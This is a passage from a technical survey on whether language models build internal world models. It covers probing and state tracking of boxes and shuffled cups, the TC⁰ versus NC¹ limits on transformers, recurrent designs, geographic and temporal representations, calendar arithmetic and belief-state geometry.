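| The direction of the next object to handle | 17.5 | 91.7 |
| Which object that is | 11.6 | 79.6 |
| The current contents of every container | 3.5 | 7.8 |

Training made the facts relevant to the goal much easier for the probes to read, but the full contents stayed almost unreadable. In a variant where the agent also had to paint objects, the model began to represent whether a nearby object still lacked a given colour, but the probes could not read the colours of all the objects.

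The network still held the full contents. Probes could read the current locations with a score of about 96 when they used the activations at the words for the objects instead of those at the last token. Much of that score may come from objects that had not moved since the opening description. The result still fits the picture from the box task, in which the model stores facts at earlier tokens and gathers the relevant ones at the last token. Li and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their results do not show which of these facts the model uses.

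The box results also suggest a new way to interpret the Othello results. The set of legal moves reveals most of the board, so a network needs the board to predict legal moves. Finding the board in such a network does not show that networks build general world models whether or not they need them. The network does not need every detail of the board, since Vafa and colleagues showed that different boards can share the same legal moves. But it needs the board far more than a language model needs to know the contents of Box 4 before anyone asks. The taxi network, which did keep a running position, also needed that position to predict nearly every token.

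### Does assembly on demand count as a world model?

In the box experiments, the models keep the opening description and the operations in their activations, each with its own tags, and calculate the contents of a box when asked about it, much as a shopkeeper might keep receipts and work out the stock from them when needed. This preserves more of the past than a running count would. For example, one can still work out what Box 0 held before the apple moved, which would be impossible from a record of the present contents alone.

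Under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a world model exists if a simple function can read the state from the activations. A linear probe at the final "the" can read the contents of the box in question fairly well. But the next few words will name those objects, so the probe is reading something close to the output, and the contents do not count as emergent. No one has found such a function for all seven boxes together, but Tang and colleagues probed only one token at a time. The definition allows the function to use every token at a layer, so a simple function of all the tokens might still work.

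A system that works out the contents of the boxes only when asked may still have a world model. If it could answer any question about the boxes correctly, after any combination of operations, it would lack only the speed of a running record. CodeLlama's more serious shortcoming is that it gets a transition wrong. Removing a pill from one box should not affect a pill in another, but CodeLlama applies the removal to both, so it can get the contents wrong even with an accurate record of the operations.

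A running record also has drawbacks. The system must select what to store before the question comes, while a model that keeps the whole text does not. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) adds a running record to a pretrained language model, as a small block of numbers that the system updates after each clue and uses in place of the full text. With 4 to 16 updates and up to 16 possible answers, this system was about four percentage points less accurate than a model that had access to all the clues when the question came. When it had to make more updates than in training, it lost some of the information from clues that later evidence did not repeat.

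Once the question arrives, such a model has to combine all the relevant sentences in the layers available. This is easy to do in parallel for a list of things put into a box, because the order makes no difference. It gets harder when each change depends on the result of the one before, as it does to a small degree when someone removes a peach and puts it back.

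## Long chains of changes: what a transformer can keep track of

In a shell game, the effect of each change can depend on all the earlier ones. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and a text lists the swaps: first and third, third and fifth, fourth and second. Each swap names only two positions, so a reader has to work out where the ball is by then to tell whether the swap moves it.

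The state is the order of the cups, and each swap is a transition. "World model" here means a representation of that order. A permutation is any rearrangement of a set of objects, and composing permutations means doing one after another. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so the state takes very little memory, but computing it after a long list of swaps is difficult for a network with a fixed number of layers.

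### Swap by swap, or in pairs

Three cups stand in a row with a ball under the middle one. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The ball moves from position 2 to 1, stays there, moves to 3, and stays there. Tracking it one swap at a time takes four steps, and a list of a thousand swaps would take a thousand.

The other method works out what neighbouring swaps do together, without asking where the ball is:

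| Swaps combined | Cup from position 1 goes to | Cup from position 2 goes to | Cup from position 3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third and fourth | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The two pairs happen to have the same effect here. The first two rows don't depend on each other, so a machine can compute both at once and then combine them into the third. The ball started at 2, so it ends at 3. These combinations form a tree in which each round halves the number of permutations left, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

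Three cups also allow a shortcut. Swapping positions i and j sends a cup at position x to i + j − x, if we count round a cycle of three in which 0 is the same as 3 and 4 the same as 1. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the sums i + j of successive swaps. After four swaps, the ball that started at x₀ is at

x₄ = c₄ − c₃ + c₂ − c₁ + x₀ = 3 − 4 + 5 − 3 + 2 = 3.

A machine can add all these terms at once, so the number of rounds need not grow with the list. Four cups still reduce to a handful of counters like this one, though in a more complicated way. No such reduction works for five cups.

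### Why five cups are hard in theory

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use this difference to argue that transformers have a limit. They compare neural networks with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, when each gate can check whether at least k of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some power of the input's length. In NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, like the number of rounds in the tree.

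1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved in 2023 that a TC⁰ circuit can compute anything it computes in a single pass, provided that the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.
2. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five shuffled objects is complete for NC¹. This means that it belongs to NC¹ and that a simple conversion turns any other problem in NC¹ into it.
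3. If a TC⁰ circuit could track five objects through lists of any length, it could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.
4. If the classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass.

The second step relies on a way to build logic out of shuffles. Take a list of four instructions: do shuffle p, do shuffle q, undo p, undo q. The p instructions are followed only if x is true, and the q instructions only if y is true. If x or y is false, any shuffle that was done is undone, and the cups end where they began. If both are true, the cups end up rearranged, provided that p and q give different results in different orders. The list therefore computes "x and y". Larger formulas are built in levels, with the rearrangements left over from one level serving as p and q in the next. With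 three or four cups, no rearrangement is left over after a few levels, but with five cups the process can continue for any number of levels.

The fourth step depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which appears to be still unproven, although AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. The most similar result was Anthropic's proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic computation, differ. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from the same month, still makes its limits on transformers conditional on the conjecture.

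The assumption about precision is fairly realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of a million tokens is only about 20. But *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that such results are sensitive to many other modelling choices, such as how attention works and how the network encodes positions.

The argument concerns lists of every length, but a network with enough layers for seven rounds of the tree can still handle a hundred shuffles. The argument also does not apply to problems with shortcuts, and it assumes that the model writes down no intermediate steps. Small differences in how a task is worded matter too. Merrill and colleagues note that Kim and Schuster's box task, in its original format, is not complete for NC¹. A story in which five people each hold a coin and keep trading coins is complete for NC¹, and so is tracking a chessboard when each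 move gives only a starting square and a destination. Standard notation, which Karvonen's chess networks take as input, also names the piece and may be easier.

### What trained transformers do

A theorem about what a network could compute does not establish what it learns in training. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) further trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. At every token, the model had to output the current order of the objects.

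To find out how it did this, they ran the model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation and so ended in different orders. During the second run, they replaced the activations of the first few tokens at one layer with those from the first run, and checked whether the answer changed to that of the first run. The number of tokens they had to replace shows how far the information about the first permutation has travelled by that layer. For a sequence of 16 permutations, ideal versions of three methods would give these numbers:

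| Method | At the input | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tree | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| All at once, after a fixed number of layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The last row assumes that the fixed number is four. The trained models showed the doubling pattern of the tree, and Li and colleagues found no evidence of either of the other methods. The share of tokens at which a linear probe could read the current order also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer doubles the length of the stretch the network has combined.

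Some of the models first determined parity, which is whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Attention heads in their early layers picked out the odd permutations, which let the network determine the parity of the final order within a few layers and rule out half the possible orders. It then used something like the tree to choose among the rest. In the models trained on three objects, the activations for the six possible orders lay at the corners of a triangular prism. Parity determined which of the two triangles an order was on, and the rest of the computation determined the corner. In the models that used the plain tree, probes could not read the parity before the last layer, and in some of these models they could not read it there either.

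Two models could learn different methods just because they saw their training data in a different order. Model size made little difference. Pythia models usually learned the plain tree if they were pretrained and the variant if they started from random weights. First training a model to predict parity reliably led it to learn the variant.

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. In the models with the parity step, the parity of the answer stayed right for longer than the answer itself. In the others, which generally lasted longer, both failed at the same length. A tree eventually runs out of layers, but 12 layers would allow far more than 100 permutations if each layer doubled the stretch. The early failures therefore show that the models had not learned the method in a fully general form.

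These results concern transitions more than states. In the middle layers, a token's activations hold the combined effect of a stretch of permutations, like a row in the table of swaps above, whatever order the objects were in before. Finding the current order in the late layers is less informative, because the model was about to output it. The model was also trained on the correct state after every change, which helped it far more than ordinary text would. Tang and colleagues found with boxes that ordinary language models gather the information they need when they reach the question.

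Merrill and colleagues trained networks on three problems and measured how many layers each problem required. All three have 60 possible states, so they differ only in structure. The first is complete for NC¹, the second has a shortcut even though the order of changes matters, and the third is addition modulo 60. On the first two, transformers needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy on longer sequences. The theory predicts this for the first problem but not for the second, which is in TC⁰, so either transformers cannot express the shortcut or training does not find it.

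### Writing the state down

A model can avoid the limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. For the cups, it would write the new order after each swap. Each order depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so each pass through the network has to compute only one change. The model handles a longer list of swaps by making more passes through the same layers.

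Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 to track sequences of changes by writing out intermediate steps, using 60 permutations of five objects. The networks learned to handle sequences about 100 times as long as their number of layers. Other ways of adding computation, such as passing activations through the same layers repeatedly or inserting blank "pause" tokens, worked only on shorter sequences.

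The 60 possible states and 60 changes form 3,600 combinations, and 60 of these lead to any given new state. Zhang and colleagues found neurons in the late layers that were active mainly for the 60 combinations that lead to one particular state. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the last layer to a state in this way. They conclude that the network contains a finite state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them.

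The neurons show that the network computes the transitions, but not that it learned a compact rule. A neuron just before the output that raises the score of one state will naturally be active whenever that state is the answer. The training data also contained all 3,600 transitions, even for a test whose sequences mixed permutations that had never appeared together in training. A table of memorised transitions would therefore have been enough.

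The network reads the written state as part of its input. Under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, that state would not count as a learned world model, because a simple function can read it straight from the text. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps its own copy of the state. When they replaced the last written state with a wrong one, the network gave the right next state only 1.7% of the time. Errors in earlier written states made almost no difference. So the network normally relied on the latest state in the text and did not check it against the list of changes.

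After further training on texts with such errors, however, the network gave the right next state 89.6% of the time, and probes could read the true previous state from its activations even though the text gave a false one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it retrieved the state it had computed one step earlier, before the false one appeared in the text. This network did have an internal record of the past separate from the written one. In another version, they trained the network on texts that skipped some steps. Probes could then read the next three states, which the listed changes already determined.

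Writing the steps down did not make the networks reliable on sequences longer than those they trained on. In one test, networks trained on sequences of up to 20 changes got every state right in 99% of sequences of length 20, 87% of length 22, 24% of length 24 and none of length 30. An older kind of recurrent network, the LSTM, made no errors at any of these lengths.

### Recurrent designs and the models of late 2026

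A recurrent network, like the memory network in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, updates one internal state at every step, so a longer input gets more updates. Merrill and colleagues found that a single recurrent layer could learn all three of their problems at any length they tested. But recurrent networks are slow to train because they process each sequence one step at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens of a sequence together.

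State-space models, such as Mamba, are designed to carry a state from token to token with an update simple enough to compute in parallel. Mamba multiplies each number in the state separately by a factor, then increases or decreases it. These multiplications give the same result in any order, so they cannot represent swaps, whose order matters. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba's computations also lie in TC⁰, and in their experiments it needed more layers for longer sequences, as the transformers did.

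Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, can mix the numbers in its state. It multiplies the state by the matrix

I − βkkᵀ,

where I leaves everything as it is, k is a direction of length one that depends on the current token, and β is a number that controls the strength of the change. Suppose k represents the contents of the first slot minus those of the second. With β = 1, the update replaces both contents with their average, and the difference is lost. With β = 2, it swaps them exactly. Whether a designer allows β to go above 1 therefore matters a great deal for the cups.

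*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested this with StateBench, a set of problems about variables in four levels of difficulty. Networks with 275 million parameters trained on lists of 8 to 256 changes and then faced lists of up to 64,000:

| Kind of change | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable gets a value once | let x = 4 | failed on much longer lists | perfect at all lengths |
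| A new value replaces the old one | x = 2 | failed on much longer lists | perfect at all lengths |
| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | failed on longer lists | perfect at all lengths |
| Two variables trade values | x, y = y, x | did not fully learn even the training lengths | learned the training lengths |

Gated DeltaNet kept working on lists of swaps up to about ten times as long as those in training when β could reach 2. It failed on anything longer than the training lists if β was kept below 2.

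The benchmark also included four commercial models from late 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All of them did well on the first two kinds of change. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The theorem does not explain this, because these models can write out intermediate steps and the third kind of change has a shortcut. Over tens of thousands of dependent changes, a model has many chances to make a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake can make the final answer wrong. Models with downloadable weights did worse. Olmo 3, with seven billion parameters, was at chance on swaps at every length, and so was a hybrid version with Gated DeltaNet layers. Ordinary pretraining alone therefore does not teach a model to track swaps, even when its design can represent them.

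Pretrained models also did much better when the changes were written in a format from an existing test of long texts than when the same changes were written in a format that named spreadsheet cells. Their scores therefore partly depend on how familiar the text looks.

Most of the stories in earlier experiments involve only the second kind of change. Even finding Mary's ball, which moves with its carrier, takes only two look-ups, however long the story is. The coin-trading story is different, because every trade can affect who ends up with which coin. To see how common such dependence is in real code, the StateBench researchers took short Python programs from another benchmark and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. The share of such steps was close to zero in many programs and close to 100% in many others. Nobody has made a similar count for ordinary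 prose.

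## Dates, places and maps

Cups and coins in a puzzle exist only in the text, so a model has to work out their state from the prompt. But during training it can learn where the Caspian Sea is or when Cleopatra died, and later recall this from the name alone. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world and a timeline of history in the activations these names produce. For such facts, "world model" means a representation of where things are or when they happened, not of how things change.

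### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

They collected six sets of names and ran each name through the Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Pythia models. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the name's last token to predict a latitude and longitude or a date. These are the R² scores on names left out of the probes' training, 60% of the way through the layers:

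| Names | Number | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, by year of death (1000 BC to AD 2000) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date (1950 to 2020) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines, by publication date (2010 to 2020) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

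The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama 2 did much better than Pythia, probably because it was trained on two trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a name also made little difference, so the models retrieve a place's location when they read its name, even without being asked. Tang and colleagues found, by contrast, that models gather the contents of boxes mainly after the question.

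To test whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons aligned with the probes' directions. They found one in the 7B model whose activation rose with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a work's title, its creator and the words "was written in 19", then held the neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. Switching off a neuron aligned with location made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". The model therefore uses some of this information to predict dates and places, but the interventions are too few to show that it uses a whole map or timeline, for instance to work out whether two people could have met.

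A timeline of this kind is stored knowledge, and it could place Cleopatra's death before Dante's without representing what year it is now. The headlines come closest to a representation of the present, because a headline's publication date was the present for its writer. "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" points fairly clearly to 2020. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not test whether the model treats that date as the present, for example when it chooses a tense.

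A timeline of dated events does not show that a model represents the order of undated events in a story. "Ben fed the cat after he had locked the door" mentions the feeding first, although it happened second. The order signals that models use to find objects in boxes follow the order of mention, so they would wrongly place the feeding first. To separate order of mention from order of events, researchers would need to probe many sentences like this one. They would then have to intervene to reverse the represented order of events and check whether the model's answers about the door changed.

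### What spelling and word associations can explain

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the model might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe could then learn from its training examples where each country lies. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average location for each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the probes scored on any Llama 2 model. The probes' high scores therefore do not establish that the model represents anything finer than countries.

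When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training, its predictions for places in that country became clearly worse but stayed well above chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely reduced its accuracy. Barenholtz ran a harder test that left out whole continents, and the probes did worse than always guessing the missing continent's average location.

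However, the model does represent some information about location within countries. Barenholtz removed all the information that a linear function could use to identify the country from Llama-2-7B's activations. A new probe trained on what remained could still partly order places within a country, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

Another objection is that word co-occurrence already contains rough geography and chronology. Barenholtz compared static word embeddings with language models on the same places and people:

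| Representation | Places (R², latitude / longitude) | Typical error for places | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged over the words in a name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The word associations behind these scores can be indirect. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Each article vector belongs to a known person or place, whereas Llama has to infer who or what a name refers to, so the comparison favours the article vectors. Their scores still show that fixed associations can support a decent map and timeline. Llama's typical error for places is less than a third of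 the article vectors' error, but its timeline is hardly better.

However, this comparison does not show that Llama learned little of its own. Llama's input is a name, not a table of word counts, so it had to learn any associations it uses. The relevant comparison is with the letters of the name. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained decoders on counts of two- to four-letter sequences in each name. He then calculated how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the Llama probes close:

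share of the gap = (R² of the probe − R² from spelling) / (1 − R² from spelling).

| Names | R² from spelling alone | Share of the gap, 7B | Share of the gap, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
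| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name gives a surprising amount of information about its location, partly because some names contain a state or a borough. Llama 2 clearly has further knowledge of where places are in the world and in the United States. For New York City, however, it predicts locations no better than spelling alone, so there is no good evidence that it has a map of the city like the one in the taxi network trained on random walks.

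Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics contain maps at all. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. Suppose that for any two months, the ratio P_ij / (P_i P_j) depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that a word-embedding model will then represent the months as a set of waves, the slowest of which are the strongest. The slowest wave goes round once a year, which puts month number m at the point

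(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

so the twelve months form a circle. With places, the slowest waves change gradually across the map, and a linear probe can combine them into a latitude and a longitude. The proofs cover only word-embedding models, but the predicted shapes match those in large language models well.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from statistics for the English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with the months of their own season. This somewhat weakens the co-occurrence objection, because the statistics have this structure as a result of how the seasons, and distances between places, affect what people write. A network that compresses these statistics acquires a roughly accurate map of the world, although its success may come only from matching people's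 writing, as Williams warns.

### Friday plus three days

If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, it could add days by rotating around it. Each day is a turn of 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4°. With Monday at 0°, Friday is at about 205.7°. Adding three days to Friday is a further turn of about 154.3°, which brings the total to 360° and returns to Monday.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They then asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, despite having the circular representations.

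In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues took the activations at the word for the starting day, changed their position on the circle, and replaced the rest with an average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing all the activations at that word. When they tried other points in the plane of Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Mistral's representation of "very early on Monday" was also slightly towards Sunday, so its circle can represent times between the days. The researchers concluded that both models use the circles to compute the answer.

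Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, revised that account for Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the model does ordinary addition and then converts the result. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. With Monday as 1, the same method for "three days after Friday" gives 5 + 3 = 8, which converts to Monday.

The evidence comes from exchanging activations between calendar questions and plain sums. Activations from "6+8=", inserted into a question about months, made the model answer "February". In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it complete a plain sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Exchanges in this second direction gave the expected number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Even when the model answered a calendar question with the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after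 October", the exchange often produced the correct sum (here, 30), so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The model also uses these 28 neurons for weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than periods of 7 or 12.

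The two sets of experiments are compatible. Engels and colleagues made their edits at the word for the starting day. Their results show that the circle there encodes which day it is, but not that the model adds by turning around it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circle for the answer appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition at layer 18. Other models may do the sum differently. Moving a date forward is a simple transition, but the question states both the starting day and the interval. These experiments did not include stories, in which a model would have to track the day from phrases such as "the next morning".

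### Layouts given in the prompt

A prompt can also describe a layout that no training text contains. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B short descriptions of layouts, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. Linear probes could identify the spatial relation from the activations almost perfectly. The sum of the average activations for "above" and "left" was also close to the average for "above and left". Across four such diagonals, the sum and the average had a mean cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

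That figure applies only after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions in which the relations differ most. In the full space, the mean cosine was 0.40. The prompts also contain the words for the relations, so a probe can succeed by detecting the word "above". A phrase that contains both "above" and "left" should resemble the sum of the two even if the model has not worked out where anything is. Adding the directions to the activations to change the output has the same weakness, because the researchers counted success by matching relation words in the model's text. A stronger test would be to ask for the position of the book relative to the table, which the sentences imply but do not state.

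Random walks avoid this problem because the text never describes the layout. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues gave three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B long lists of words. Each word was next to the previous one on a hidden line or grid, as in Matsutani and colleagues' lists of fruits. As the list grew, distances between the words' activations came to match distances on the hidden grid.

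The models continued the walk reliably when it was in a response they had already begun. They struggled when it was in the user's message, although only an instruction and some formatting separated the walk from the answer. The map was no worse in this condition, so the problem was in how the models used it.

In a harder task, the models saw several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and had to apply it to a new word. They were right about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid. To test whether the rule itself was the difficulty, Lepori and colleagues gave the models each word's coordinates instead of a walk, and some then scored above 75%. A word's activations also matched the grid less closely in the example pairs than in the walk. The models had built the map from the walk but had largely failed to apply it to the examples. Four commercial models that write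 out their reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, had some success but were unreliable.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, presented at ICLR in 2026, tested a similar ability through behaviour alone, using mazes. It covered Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. With a chain of thought, Gemini solved 80–86% of mazes on grids from five by five to seven by seven when the input listed which cells were connected, but only 16–34% when the input showed the maze as a visual grid. In follow-up questions about distances, the models included nearly all the relevant information in their written reasoning but did not use it to give consistent answers.

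The paper concludes that language models do not develop robust spatial world models. The results do show that these models could not reliably use a layout in every form they received it. But a list of connections already contains the routes between neighbouring cells, while a model must first work these out from a drawing. Gemini may have failed at that step, or it may have built a map and failed to use it, as the Gemma models did. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these failures. Newer models have superseded Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the scores in both the grid and the maze tests are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

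## Words and moves still to come

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a network represents the present state or a stored fact such as the location of a city. A network might also represent what comes later in its text, such as the word that will end a line of verse or the move after next. "World model" here means a representation of a state, and the question is how much of the future that representation includes.

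A language model's internal state should carry some information about future words or moves, because anything that represents the present state also carries information about what can happen next. For example, a probe on Othello-GPT could probably predict the move after next better than chance because the present board limits which moves will be legal, so its success would not show that the network had looked ahead.

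### What a predictor has to remember

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the connection with a process that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. Its hidden state is the step that comes next. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know the state, but can assign each step a probability and update it with Bayes' rule after every digit.

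Let η be the row of three probabilities. Let T(x) be a table of the chances that the process, starting from a given state, writes x and moves to another given state. After the observer sees x, the new probabilities are

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Suppose the first digit is a 1. Each step had a probability of 1/3 beforehand. The step that writes a 1 was certain to produce this digit, the random step had an even chance of producing it, and the step that writes a 0 could not have produced it. This gives weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 0, or 2/3, 1/3 and 0 once they are scaled to add up to 1. The process has now moved on by one step, so the random step comes next with probability 2/3 and the 0 with probability 1/3. Here is the same calculation continued for two more digits:

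| Digits so far | Next step writes 0 | Next step writes 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of the four rows give even odds for the next digit but different odds for the digit after it. A network trained only to predict the next token does not improve its current prediction by distinguishing these rows.

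Shai and colleagues call η a belief state and argue that training should preserve differences in it even when they don't affect the next token, because they may affect a later one. A network that discards them will eventually predict worse. But a transformer could instead recompute them from the earlier digits when they matter, so only experiments can show whether trained transformers keep them.

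### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on two other processes. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. With the probabilities they chose, the process stays in the same state 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then produces the token matching its current state 85% of the time.

A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point towards one corner, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. B and C move the points towards the other two corners in the same way. Repeating these moves produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. The theory therefore predicts exactly where in the triangle each input belongs.

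The researchers fitted a linear function from the 64 activations at the end of the network to these predicted points, and its outputs formed the fractal. A function fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points all collapsed to the centre, so the fitting procedure alone had not produced the pattern.

However, the fractal is weak evidence that the network represents the more distant future. In Mess3, the odds for the next letter completely determine the belief, so any network that predicts the next letter well must encode much the same triangle just before its output. The belief would not count as emergent under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

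The other process, called RRXOR, gives better evidence. It generates two random digits, then a 1 if they differed or a 0 if they matched. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states in the network's activations with the true distances and found an R² of 0.95, but the R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token odds. The network therefore distinguished situations that differ only in what comes after the next digit.

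The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. They did not edit the activations, so it is unknown whether the network uses this arrangement to update its beliefs. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Their processes have at most five hidden states. For a board game or ordinary text, a complete set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could keep only a compressed version.

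A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), examined how a transformer computes these beliefs. In a network trained on Mess3, the activations after the attention step form a different fractal from the one Bayes' rule predicts, and the predicted fractal appears only at the end of the network. Attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, giving distant ones less weight, instead of revising a belief one token at a time. As in Othello-GPT, the network computes the state from the whole input.

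On a larger task, next-token training gave weaker results. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to write routes between points in networks of 100 points. The study compared the models' activations on routes that had the same goal and were about to reach the same point. On random networks, the average similarity was 0.29 with next-token training and 0.44 when the model also had to predict the three tokens after the next one.

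But training models to predict further ahead also led them to learn false transitions. In a toy example, the training data contained only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, training on two steps at once strengthened a move from A to D, which never occurs in the data.

### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations at one token might contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the network computes information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones.

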